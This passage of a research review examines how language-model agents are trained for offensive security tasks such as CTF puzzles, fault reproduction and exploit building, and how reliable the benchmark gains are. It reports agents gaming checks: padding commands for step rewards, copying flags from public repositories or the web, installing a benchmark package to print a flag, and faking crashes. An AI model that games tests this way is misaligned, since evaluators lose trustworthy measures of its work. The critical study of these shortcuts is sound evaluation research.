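This caused problems on hard puzzles. Suppose none of eight attempts in a group finds the flag, but four have working code and earn 0.8, while the other four earn 0.3 because their code crashes. The average is 0.55, so the attempts with working code get an advantage of 0.25, whatever the code computes. Muzsai and colleagues found that their models learned to earn these smaller rewards instead of looking for the flag, so they trained on easy puzzles only. Even on those, the models learned to earn the smaller rewards first. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 training steps, while the share of correct flags rose slowly from 10%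 to 30% over the whole run.

After training, the model solved 88% of the test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, but only 24% in at least five. The size of the improvement is unclear because Muzsai and colleagues give the starting score as 35% in the text and 10% in the tables. The two scores may refer to different sets of puzzles, since the 10% covers all 50 test puzzles, while in the text they describe the trained model's results as coming from the easy ones.

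They also trained a version with hints in the prompt. It did about as well on the one-in-eight measure, at 90%, but solved only 14% of the puzzles in most of its attempts. On picoCTF, a set of 120 challenges of many kinds, the version trained with hints did better, gaining 11 points while the other gained one. Since 95 of those challenges include files that the agent could not handle well, this reversal depends on a small number of tasks.

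### Walkthroughs first, then a live environment

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning in two stages, the first of which needs no running target. The researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, collected more than 500 published walkthroughs of practice machines and extracted the commands and outputs. A language model then invented a thought to precede each command. Given the walkthrough up to some step, the model being trained proposes the next command, and its reward depends on how closely that command matches the expert's. This is closer to imitation than to RLVR, because a different command that would have worked earns little reward.

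The second stage is RLVR on InterCode-CTF. Testing the resulting model on the same benchmark would not be fair, so Kong and colleagues tested it on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning.

| Training | AutoPenBench, solved of 33 | Cybench, solved of 40 |
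|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| First stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Second stage only | 3 | 4 |
| Both stages | 8 | 6 |

Combining the two stages worked better than either alone on AutoPenBench, where the score rose from 3.0% to 24.2%. On Cybench, the score rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, a gain of three tasks. SFT on the same walkthroughs brought no improvement, whereas it had a large effect in PrivEsc-LLM. One possible reason is that PrivEsc-LLM learned from an agent's own reasoning, recorded in the scaffold the student would use, while people wrote these walkthroughs and a model added the reasoning later.

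The online reward also gave credit for each step: 0.1 for a command that ran, −0.1 for one that failed, and 1.0 for the flag. An agent whose commands all run earns 1.1 for a flag on its second turn and 1.7 for a flag on its eighth. The reward therefore favors slower solutions and encourages an agent to pad its attempts with harmless commands. The trained model used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the original, so its token use there gives no sign of padding.

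### Training the planner and leaving the agent alone

Long attempts make reinforcement learning slow and compute-intensive. On CyberGym, where the agent has to trigger a known fault in a large program, GPT-5.5 averaged nearly seven minutes and about 1.7 million tokens per attempt. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains only a planner, an open-weight Qwen model that writes a strategy of up to 2,000 tokens covering where to look in the code, what sort of input to build and how to check the result. A second model, the executor, carries out the strategy. Its parameters never change, so it can be a commercial model that outsiders cannot train.

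For each training task, the planner wrote 16 strategies in two groups of eight. Within each group, the prompts encouraged different ideas, such as treating the file format as a possible problem or modifying an existing test file, so that the attempts would not all use the same approach.

Du and colleagues found that the pass-or-fail result of the differential check was too sparse to train on, so they scored progress on a scale of milestones from 0 (no meaningful progress) to 7 (reproducing the intended fault). Milestone 6 is a crash of the wrong kind. The step from 6 to 7 adds 4 of the 12 available points, more than any other step. But the planner trains on log(1 + points), so this step adds only 0.37 to the reward, less than the 0.51 for writing any candidate input once the agent has found the right code. Dividing by the standard deviation restores some of the contrast between milestones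 6 and 7 in groups where every attempt reaches at least milestone 6.

The planner trained on 260 CyberGym tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the executor. The test allowed up to eight attempts at each of 200 other tasks, with notes on earlier failures available in later attempts.

| Executor | No planner | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
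| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Training improved the planner by 12 to 15 points, and the gains carried over to two executors not used in training. But the untrained planner is a weak baseline, because all three executors did better when they revised their own approach after each failure. The trained planner beats this self-revision by 4 to 7.5 points. RLVR may account for only part of the improvement, since the planner first went through SFT on trajectories from two commercial coding agents, and Du and colleagues give no score for that stage alone.

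GPT-5.5 also solved more tasks on its first try with a strategy from the trained planner (47.0%) than without one (23.5%). The notes carried forward between attempts include feedback from the fixed build, an advantage Tencent's agents did not have. The split separates tasks but not projects, so the planner may have practised on other faults in the same programs.

Written advice can produce gains of this size without changing a model's parameters. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had models review their attempts at fewer than 200 CyberGym tasks and rewrite their own instructions. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 38% to 55%, and GPT-5.4 from 49% to 67.5%. Ullah and colleagues chose this method partly because reinforcement learning requires a purpose-built environment and a reward that a program can compute, and both are scarce in security.

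### Vulnerability reproduction at a model developer

OSS-Fuzz eases that scarcity for one kind of task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two general-purpose open models, Pro with about a trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. Xiaomi trained them with reinforcement learning on programming, office work, design and security. In the security tasks, the agent gets a project's source code, a compiled program and a description of a fault, and must produce an input that triggers the fault. Xiaomi chose this task because OSS-Fuzz holds tens of thousands of confirmed faults, more than any other source of security tasks.

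Security made up only 4% of the training mix, but each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so it included about 1,000 security attempts. The system discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, since their advantages would be zero.

The reward does not use a differential check. Xiaomi takes two facts from the original sanitizer report: the type of fault, and the function in the project's code where the crash occurred. An input counts as a success if its own crash matches both. The image viewer from the previous section, which trusts an impossible width, shows how the two checks differ:

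| Input | Is it the target fault? | Differential check | Type and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible width | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| An impossible width that the incomplete fix still lets through | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| A damaged colour table, which the same update happened to repair | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| An impossible width that causes a crash later, in another function | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |

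The second and third rows show the errors Xiaomi wanted to avoid, and the last row shows an error the new check can introduce. The new check would also accept a different fault of the same type in the same function. Lbath and colleagues used both checks together in one of CyberForge's pipelines. This is stricter, but each attempt then needs two builds. Matching two strings takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same crash, whereas using a language model as the judge may give different results from one run to the next.

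Wrong verdicts do more damage in GRPO than in rejection sampling. When a verifier wrongly fails a good trajectory, rejection sampling loses one example, but GRPO trains the model against it. In the example with three successes out of eight, suppose the verifier marks one of the three as a failure. The average reward drops to −0.5 and that attempt's advantage changes from 1.25 to −0.5, so the update makes a correct solution less likely.

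Xiaomi also released a smaller model alongside the large ones, and its results show most clearly what the training added. The open model it was built on, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 5.7% of an internal set of vulnerability reproduction tasks. SFT on data generated by MiMo raised this to 31.3%, and GRPO on about 1,000 security tasks raised it to 47.0%. As with PrivEsc-LLM, SFT contributed more of the gain, and RLVR added roughly 15 points. The test tasks follow the same distribution as the training tasks, so the result does not show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of security work.

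On CyberGym, Pro scored 94.0%, against 40.0% for its predecessor, and Flash scored 95.1%. These scores reflect more than RLVR, because the new models also went through a round of training on agent trajectories, a short SFT stage and a final stage of learning from specialized teachers. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym environments it considered flawed, so its scores are not directly comparable with Tencent's 84.8%. CyberGym's tasks and the training tasks both come from OSS-Fuzz, and Xiaomi does not mention removing the overlap in its account of how it built the training tasks.

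Scores also rose, but stayed lower, on tests that require more than a crash. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a full exploit, Pro scored 47.9, up from its predecessor's 16.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, Pro scored 17.8 and Flash 6.0, although Flash had been slightly better at triggering faults.

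## How training changes what the agent does

Training can raise a student's score by adding security knowledge or by teaching it a better working routine, such as testing each change before moving on. The score alone doesn't separate these effects, but several groups also recorded how their agents worked before and after training.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that leading models know much of what CTF challenges require and that the main bottleneck is applying it. Muzsai and colleagues saw an example early in their reinforcement learning runs. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote valid Python code for a cryptography puzzle but gave a made-up answer in the same response, before the code had run. The wrong answer ended the attempt even when the code would have found the flag.

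A model trained to answer security questions shows a similar pattern. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised scores on two threat-analysis tests by 5.8 and 9.7 points, while scores on two security knowledge tests changed by −2.4 and +0.5. However, that model does not operate a machine, so agents' trajectories are better evidence.

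### Checking more often and repairing better

Lbath and colleagues labelled the commands of their CyberForge agents as exploring, editing or verifying, with more than one label where a command did several things. They then split the SEC-bench repair tasks by whether the agent checked its work after an edit:

score = c·q_v + (1 − c)·q_u

Here c is the share of tasks on which the agent made such a check, q_v is the share of those tasks it solved, and q_u is the share of the other tasks it solved. The equation holds for any agent, so it can show which of these shares account for a gain, but not why they changed.

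Before training, the 31B model checked its work on 92.7% of tasks, or 139 of 150. It repaired 87 of those (62.6%) and none of the other 11:

0.927 × 62.6% + 0.073 × 0% = 58.0%

After training with GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, the agent checked its work on every task and repaired 109 of them, so coverage (c) was 100% and both q_v and the score were 72.7%. The increase in coverage accounts for almost a third of the 14.7-point gain in score, although Lbath and colleagues describe coverage as barely moving. If c had risen to 100% and q_v had stayed at 62.6%, the score would have gained 4.6 points. The other 10.1 points came from the higher q_v.

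The 12B model had a different problem. Before training, it checked its work on only 20.7% of tasks. When it edited anything, it typically issued 14 edit commands, and its median number of completed edit-and-check cycles was zero. It also produced malformed output on 38 tasks. Training raised the checking rate c to 82.7% and cut malformed outputs to two or none, depending on the teacher, while q_v stayed flat.

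q_v stayed flat, and it cannot have been high. The better of the two trained 12B students made 25 successful repairs and checked its work on 124 tasks, a rate of 20%. Even if it had checked its work on every task, at that rate it would have solved one in five, far fewer than the untrained 31B model. The routine gets the smaller model as far as testing a repair, but most of its repairs are still wrong.

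The split does not cleanly separate routine from knowledge. The few tasks on which the untrained 12B model reached a check were probably among the easier ones, so the trained model may have needed some additional skill to keep the same success rate on four times as many. The 31B model's higher q_v could also come from better testing habits. Lbath and colleagues take the gains on PatchEval, whose programming languages do not appear in the training data, as a sign that the students learned general concepts. But the habit of testing an edit also carries over from C to Python, so it could explain the gains too.

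A lack of knowledge can look different. On the host from the withheld family, the student trained by Normann and colleagues recognized the way in every time but usually could not use it to take control of the machine.

### Habits copied from the teacher

GPT-5.4-mini wrote a change and tested it in a single command in 51% of its turns, compared with 7% to 11% for the untrained Gemma models. After training on GPT-5.4-mini's trajectories, the 12B student did so in 55% of turns, up from 7%, and the 31B student in 22%, up from 9%. Students of the same sizes taught by Gemma did not learn to do this, so Lbath and colleagues call it a fingerprint of the teacher.

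The 12B student adopted the habit more fully than the 31B student but improved less on SEC-bench, gaining 8.0 points compared with 14.7.

Training can also make an agent less repetitive. Cyber-Zero measured the share of attempts in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row. Averaged over the three CTF benchmarks, that share fell after training from 46.4% to 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, from 22.5% to 10.6% for the 14B model and from 17.4% to 7.4% for the 32B model. An agent limited to 40 turns can solve more tasks just by wasting fewer turns.

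Two successful trajectories can differ in value because students copy how a teacher works. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) ranks successful trajectories from software repair agents by their structure, favouring those that focus more on the relevant fix as they proceed. Students trained on the top-ranked trajectories consistently outperformed those trained on a random selection. Every trajectory had passed the tests, so a pass-or-fail verifier could not have distinguished them.

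### Tasks gained and lost

Training also shifts the set of tasks a student model solves towards those its teacher can solve. Lbath and colleagues compared the SEC-bench tasks each model solved before and after training with GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher.

| Student | Solved before | Of these, still solved after | Total solved after | Share gained of the tasks the teacher could solve and the student could not |
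|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | 0 | 14 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13 | 4 | 25 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87 | 79 | 109 | 62% |

After training, the smallest student could no longer solve any of the nine tasks it had solved before. It solved 14 new ones, all of which the teacher could also solve. The largest student could still solve most of the tasks it had solved before training. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the small models' capacity limits what they can learn from this data.

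Some of the losses may be due to chance. A model that solves 6% of tasks may solve a different 6% on a second run, so when a student fails a task that its base model solved, the base model may never have been able to solve it reliably. Running the untrained models twice would show how many solved tasks change without training.

The same doubt applies to another of their findings. Students taught by GPT-5.4-mini and by Gemma solved different tasks. Together, the 31B pair scored 82.0%, counting a task as solved if either student solved it, while GPT-5.4-mini itself scored 74.0%. Lbath and colleagues attribute the pair's higher score to complementary teachers, but the pair had two attempts at each task and GPT-5.4-mini had only one. A second attempt helps even without a second teacher. Zhuo and colleagues report that it raised the 14B Cyber-Zero model's score on NYU CTF Bench from 7.7% to 9.6%.

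### When students pass their teacher

The 31B student solved ten SEC-bench tasks that neither its base model nor its teacher had solved, but it solved two fewer tasks than the teacher overall. On PatchEval, the student scored 14.8% and the teacher 13.0%, a difference of about four repairs in 230. The 32B students in CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero also outperformed their teachers, as did OpenAegis.

All of these teachers solved fewer than half of the test tasks, so rejection sampling probably had many failures to remove. A reliable teacher leaves less room for this kind of improvement. The teacher used by Normann and colleagues succeeded in 119 of 120 runs, and their student did not match it. But a student may not surpass a teacher that often fails, either. CVE-Factory's student scored below its teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, which solved only 41.27% of LiveCVEBench.

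Gemma 4 31B improved on SEC-bench by learning from its own successes, but its PatchEval score rose only from 12.2% to 12.4%. Training on selected successes seems to have helped the model mainly on tasks set up like those it had practised on.

### Did OpenAegis absorb the written procedure?

The trajectories used to train OpenAegis came from GLM-5.2 working with a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues claim that OpenAegis internalized the procedure, because it follows the steps without the text in its prompt. They counted two of those steps: exploring possible inputs with suitable tools, and validating the evidence.

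| Model | Procedure in the prompt? | Exploration calls per attempt | Validation calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | No | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| GLM-5.2 (teacher) | Yes | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 (before training) | No | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OpenAegis (after training) | No | 1.32 | 1.05 |

Yang and colleagues did not train a student on unguided trajectories for comparison, but their other results partly make up for this. Without the procedure, GLM-5.2 used the exploration step in 3.78% of its attempts on CyberGym and solved 43.3% of the tasks. Even if every attempt with that step had succeeded, fewer than one in eleven successful trajectories would have contained it. A student trained on the unguided teacher's trajectories would have had few examples of it to copy, so OpenAegis probably learned these steps from the guided trajectories.

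OpenAegis only partly learned to explore and validate as its guided teacher did. It made about two thirds as many exploration calls per attempt as the teacher and half as many validation calls, although it had an hour per task and the teacher had 15 minutes.

Other changes seem to come from the teacher's style. OpenAegis averages 5.5 operations per shell call, up from 2.7 before training. The teacher, GLM-5.2, averages 5.27 without the procedure and 4.67 with it, so the procedure cannot explain the increase. Shell calls also rose from 70.1% to 89.9% of all tool calls, as OpenAegis largely stopped using the separate tool for reading files. This resembles how CyberForge's students copied GPT-5.4-mini's combined commands.

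Yang and colleagues also describe OpenAegis as more disciplined in its testing. It compiled programs with a memory-error sanitizer 1,795 times, against 155 for Qwen 3.5, and checked sanitizer output 2,099 times, against 1,281. These are totals over all the trajectories they analysed, so more or longer trajectories would also raise them. That could explain much of the increase in output checks, but probably not the elevenfold increase in compilations. The share of attempts with five or more submissions fell from 10.4% to 2.0%, perhaps because OpenAegis succeeded more often, and an agent that finds a working input early has no reason to submit more.

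None of these counts shows that the absorbed steps caused agents to solve more tasks. It would help to have separate success rates for attempts that used the steps and attempts that did not, similar to the split for CyberForge. That comparison could still mislead if agents use the steps mainly on certain kinds of task.

Training can also change an agent's behaviour without improving its results. In *SecureVibe* (2026), a study of coding agents, one training method broadly increased security planning, coding and testing. The main score did not reflect this because the code did worse on tests of its ordinary functions.

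Evidence on giving agents written procedures is mixed as well. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF challenges with four different amounts of written guidance. The model solved the challenge in 35 of 45 runs without guidance and 39 of 45 with the most guidance. This gain of 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6) is compatible with anything from a modest harm to a large benefit.

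Chacko and colleagues suggest that precise and immediate feedback from the tools already corrects the agent, so written guidance adds less. They also acknowledge that there was little room to improve, because 77.8% of runs succeeded unaided. GLM-5.2 had much more room to improve on CyberGym, and there the procedure did raise its score, in a quarter of the time.

Guidance can also mislead an agent. On one challenge that required measuring response times, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with a shorter set of attack templates but in only one of three with the full documentation. The full version included lessons from earlier sessions that steered the agent towards an unsuitable technique. Three runs per condition are weak evidence, but Yang and colleagues similarly note that GLM-5.2 can rely too heavily on their procedure. A user can delete bad advice from a prompt, but OpenAegis would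 need further training to lose a bad habit it had learned.

### When a little training lowered the score

In three experiments, a model scored lower after training on a small dataset than it had with no training. To judge how much these drops mean, the last column estimates how far two scores typically differ by chance, using the standard error

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks. This is a rough guide, because it treats the scores as independent although both models attempted the same tasks.

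| Experiment | Training data | Score before and after | Drop in tasks | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge, Gemma 4 12B on SEC-bench | 220 trajectories | 8.7% → 3.6% | About 8 of 150 | 2.8 points |
| CTF-Dojo, Qwen3-14B on three CTF benchmarks | 100 trajectories | 20.1% → 19.8% | 1 of 323 | 3.1 points |
| Cyber-Zero, Qwen3-14B on InterCode-CTF | A tenth of the challenges | 60.4% → 58.2% | 2 of 91 | 7.3 points |

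The two smaller drops are each well within chance variation, so they are not evidence of harm. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, Zhuo and colleagues also found that the 8B and 32B models improved after training on the same 100 trajectories.

CyberForge's drop is harder to dismiss. It is 1.8 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 15 comparisons. Lbath and colleagues conclude that training on a dataset too small to teach the workflow is worse than no training. This is plausible, since training might disrupt a student's old workflow before it has learned the new one. But they varied the amount of data for only one student and one teacher. If their explanation is right, the student trained on 220 trajectories should have checked its work less often or produced more malformed output than the one trained on 880. The same labels could be used to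 test this.

Poorly made trajectories hurt performance far more than small datasets did. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sessions that one model had written in a single pass, its score on InterCode-CTF fell from 41.8% to 25.3%, and it solved nothing on NYU CTF Bench or Cybench. The share of its InterCode-CTF attempts that contained a repeated-action loop rose from 36.0% to 73.5%.

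## How far the benchmark gains show real attacking skill

A model's benchmark score can rise because the model has become a better attacker. It can also rise by chance, because the agent read exposed flags, or because the model had seen the solutions before. The student models trained on CTF challenges are the easiest to check, because their scores represent small numbers of solved tasks.

### Recounting the solved tasks

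CTF-Dojo's largest student model, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving about 71 of 323 tasks to solving 103. The table converts the percentages from Zhuo and colleagues into task counts. The 95% confidence intervals use the standard error formula from the previous section.

| Test set | Level | Solved before | Solved after | Tasks gained | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
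| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | High school | 60 | 76 | 16 | 17.6 (5.2 to 29.9) |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | University | 9 | 20 | 11 | 5.7 (0.5 to 11.0) |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Professional | 2 | 7 | 5 | 12.5 (−1.1 to 26.1) |
| All 323 tasks | | 71 | 103 | 32 | 9.9 (3.1 to 16.7) |

The overall gain is too large to plausibly be chance, but half of it comes from InterCode-CTF, a set of school-level puzzles that rarely involve breaking into anything. Only two of its 91 tasks are binary exploitation and two involve websites, so at least 12 of the 16 extra solves came from other categories, such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Attackers use those skills too, but solving school-level puzzles is very different from carrying out an intrusion.

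The professional-level gain is the most interesting and the least certain. Its standard error is

SE = √[0.05 × 0.95/40 + 0.175 × 0.825/40] = 6.9 points

so the interval around the 12.5-point gain includes zero. The formula is crude for counts as small as two, and it ignores the fact that both models attempted the same 40 tasks. A better test looks only at the tasks where the two models' results differ. In the best case for training, the student kept its two old solves and added five. If training had made no difference, each of those five changes could have gone either way, like a coin toss, and all five would agree with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If the student instead lost both old solves and gained seven new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time.

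Other student models also improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The two smaller CTF-Dojo models each gained two tasks on Cybench, and each of the eight Cyber-Zero models gained between two and five. Training on CTF material therefore probably helps with professional-level challenges, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Cyber-Zero's 32B student leaned less on easy puzzles. It gained 15 tasks on InterCode-CTF, 17 on NYU CTF Bench and five on Cybench.

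### Why the headline gains shrank

The abstracts of the two papers gave maximum gains of 13.1 points for Cyber-Zero and 11.6 for CTF-Dojo. The revised figures are 11.4 and 9.9. The trained models' scores did not change between versions. What changed was the score of the untrained Qwen3-32B, which rose from 20.3% to 22.0% and serves as the starting point in both papers:

Cyber-Zero: 33.4 − 20.3 = 13.1, revised to 33.4 − 22.0 = 11.4

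CTF-Dojo: 31.9 − 20.3 = 11.6, revised to 31.9 − 22.0 = 9.9

All of the increase came from InterCode-CTF, where the untrained model's score went from 60.0% to 65.9%. Those scores match 60 solved tasks out of 100 and 60 out of 91. The 14B model's 55 solves likewise give 55.0% of 100 and 60.4% of 91. Zhuo and colleagues seem to have first divided the untrained models' solves by all 100 tasks, including the nine they could not set up, but divided the trained models' solves by the 91 that worked. That would have made training look more effective than it was.

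This can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model's starting score on InterCode-CTF moved the other way, from 46.5% to 41.8%. The model's overall gain grew from 9.0 points to 9.9.

A correction of 1.7 points equals about five tasks, as many as the 32B student gained on Cybench. The starting score on Cybench may also be unstable. In the running text of an earlier version of the Cyber-Zero paper, Zhuo and colleagues reported that the untrained 32B model scored 12.5% there, or five tasks instead of two. If that score is right, training added only two tasks.

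### Flags without an attack

Even a correct count of flags may overstate skill, since an agent can get a flag without carrying out the attack the challenge was meant to test. Milner and colleagues built CTF-Abacus to examine how agents reach their flags. Their August 2026 audit covers 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. An observed exploit backed 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

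CTF-Abacus turns each trajectory into an ordered list of commands and outputs, and labels every step with a technique and a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploitation. It then looks for the step where the flag first appears and the first step that actually exploits the target. A text search finds the flag, but recognizing an exploit takes judgement, so two language models from different companies each do that separately. A flag recovery counts as backed by an attack if the flag came from the target after an exploit.

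The toy challenge with the shifted letters shows the possible routes. The right-hand column gives the results for the 1,056 flags the agents recovered.

| Route in the toy challenge | Verdict | Recovered flags |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a script that reverses the shift, and the script prints the flag | Attack observed | 770 (72.9%) |
| The agent works out the letters in its reasoning, without running anything | Derived, confirmed by a person | 115 (10.9%) |
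| The agent finds the flag in another file that someone left readable | Exposed | 151 (14.3%) |
| The agent remembers the flag or finds it online | Recalled or looked up | 17 (1.6%) |
| The agent guesses, the flag leaks from the run's own text, or the source is unclear | Other | 3 (0.3%) |

The 62% to 87% range covers only the first row. Flags that the agent derived in its reasoning are also legitimate solutions, and including them brings the share of recoveries with support to 83.8%. Most of the rest are flags exposed by badly sealed challenges. For these strong models, exposed flags outnumbered recalled and looked-up ones by about nine to one.

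To check the labels, security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 recoveries without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "attack observed" verdicts and 86.7% of those where the flag came from the target without a demonstrated exploit. A sample of 92 would contain only about 15 verdicts of the second kind, so the 86.7% figure is rough. People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

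The judges had no reference solutions, which matters most for easy challenges. If the intended exploit is to search a file for readable text, it can look like stumbling on an exposed flag. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell the difference. The InterCode-CTF figure, with an observed attack in about 64% of recoveries, may therefore be too low. This ambiguity probably explains less of the Cybench result, because the challenges there are at professional level and 31.0% of the recovered flags had neither an observed attack nor a confirmed derivation.

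A flag checker gives full marks for a correct flag even if the model never had access to the target. On one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website because of a network fault, so it found the solution in the organizers' public code repository and submitted the flag. On an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, remarked that the challenge was well known and produced the flag anyway.

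### What the audit means for the trained students

Milner and colleagues warn that the same weakness affects training data. Rejection sampling keeps every trajectory that ends in the right flag, so a student model may learn to look for exposed flags or to give an answer without evidence. Even CTF-Dojo's per-run flags may be in a file that the agent can open without an attack.

Milner and colleagues tried filtering the data with a keyword rule applied to the command that first produced the flag, but it marked attack-backed and unsupported recoveries as suspicious at nearly the same rate (28.2% and 29.0%). The same command can be sound analysis in one attempt and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before, so removing unsupported recoveries from a training set requires examining whole trajectories.

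The audit covered general models such as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 but none of the trained students. Two of its four benchmarks, InterCode-CTF and Cybench, are also among the three test sets for CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, so defects in those challenges could have helped the students too. However, the audit's rates do not apply directly to the students. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had a mixture of attack-backed and other recoveries, so how a challenge is solved depends on the agent as well as the challenge. The students also used a different scaffold, and Zhuo and colleagues had repaired some of the tasks.

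Comparing scores before and after training partly controls for shortcuts, because the untrained model could reach the same exposed flags. Shortcuts would inflate the gain only if training made the student better at finding or using them. This is possible, since a student that explores more files and wastes fewer turns will also find more exposed flags. Running CTF-Abacus on the students' test attempts before and after training would show whether shortcuts inflated the gain, and running it on CTF-Dojo's 486 training trajectories would show how many contain an attack.

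### Reused and live challenges

Another problem with old challenges is that their solutions are public. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoided this by entering agents in competitions that were still running. It tested three commercial models, each with two scaffolds, in five competitions in 2025. A proxy made all the agents look like one team to the organizers and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the experiment barely affected the rankings. Each agent still saw only its own progress.

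With up to three attempts per challenge, the agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of a repaired version of NYU CTF Bench. Every combination of model and scaffold did better on the reused NYU challenges, usually by a factor of two or more.

Contamination is one explanation, since NYU CTF Bench contains challenges from 2017 to 2023 and all three models learned from text collected later. The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime gives the competitions roughly similar ratings, but Lee and colleagues call this a coarse measure and say they cannot separate the two effects. The ratio of 14.4 to 6.3 therefore does not measure how much contamination inflates a score.

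Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to rely only on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. The number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They read this as a sign of contamination, but the drop is only 1.6 standard errors. The instruction might also have reduced the models' use of general security knowledge, and a model may be unable to identify which ideas come from memory of a particular challenge.

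The evidence on web search is much clearer. Giving the D-CIPHER agent a search tool raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models. Lee and colleagues found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a published writeup. In one attempt, it installed the benchmark's package and printed the flag from it. The 71 attempts could account for all 62 extra solves if most of them succeeded on challenges the agent would otherwise have failed.

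Contamination affects a student's gain less directly than its score, because the student and its untrained base share the same pretraining data. If both can use a memorized solution, both scores rise and the gain stays the same. But the base may have memorized the key idea and still fail because it repeats the same command for 40 turns. If training stops the repetition, the student can use that idea to capture flags, and the gain will be larger on old challenges than on new ones.

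A test on live competitions, before and after training, would measure this. Zhuo and colleagues propose a live benchmark as future work for CTF-Dojo.

### How well the safeguards answer these doubts

Several groups designed their tests to rule out memory or shortcuts, with different strengths.

The simplest safeguard is to test with held-out values, such as the new passwords and programs on PrivEsc-LLM's test hosts. This stops a student model from succeeding by repeating a stored password, but it doesn't test whether the model can exploit a kind of weakness it wasn't trained on. PrivEsc-LLM usually failed on the Docker host, the only test of a deliberately withheld weakness.

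Differential checks avoid the problem of exposed and guessed flags because they don't use flags. They can still be tricked, and Lee and Brumley had to disable a function in their target that would have let an agent fake a crash by exiting with a crash's status code. Differential checks also can't rule out that a model is relying on memory. The faults in CyberGym come from public records, so a model may have read about the bug or its fix. Nor do these checks detect overlap between training and test tasks, which may be a problem for OpenAegis and Xiaomi's models.

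Tests in other programming languages are the strongest of these checks for memorization, because memorized details of the training projects help little there. The student models from CyberForge and CVE-Factory improved on such tests, but the tests covered only repairing faults, not triggering or exploiting them.

### From a crash to a working attack

For agents trained on real software, the larger gap is between passing the verifier's check and carrying out an attack. In the image viewer example, the agent succeeds once its file crashes the vulnerable program. An attacker would still have to control what the program overwrites, find where its code and data are in memory, and make it run the attacker's instructions, despite defences in the program and the operating system.

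*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks that start where CyberGym's end. The agent receives the source code, a description of the fault and an input that already triggers it, and has to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorized code. Of the tasks, 520 target ordinary programs, 185 target V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and 193 target the Linux kernel. The researchers rebuilt the ordinary programs without sanitizers, which halt a program at the first memory error and so prevent further exploitation.

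To succeed, an agent must obtain a fresh flag that only unauthorized code can reach. A second agent then reads the trajectory to check that the attack used the intended vulnerability, much as CTF-Abacus does. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%) and GLM-5.1 on four (0.4%). Turning the defences on lowered the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

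Most of ExploitGym's 520 tasks in ordinary programs came from CyberGym, so results on the two can be roughly compared. In experiments by Du and colleagues, GLM-5.1 without a planner triggered the fault in 67% of 200 CyberGym tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 77%. In the 520 ExploitGym tasks, where the trigger was already supplied, GLM-5.1 built a working attack in four and GPT-5.5 in 71. The CyberGym runs allowed up to eight attempts, so the figures don't exactly measure the gap between triggering a fault and building a working attack. GLM-5.1 used an average of 118 of its 120 minutes per task, so giving up early doesn't explain its low ExploitGym score.

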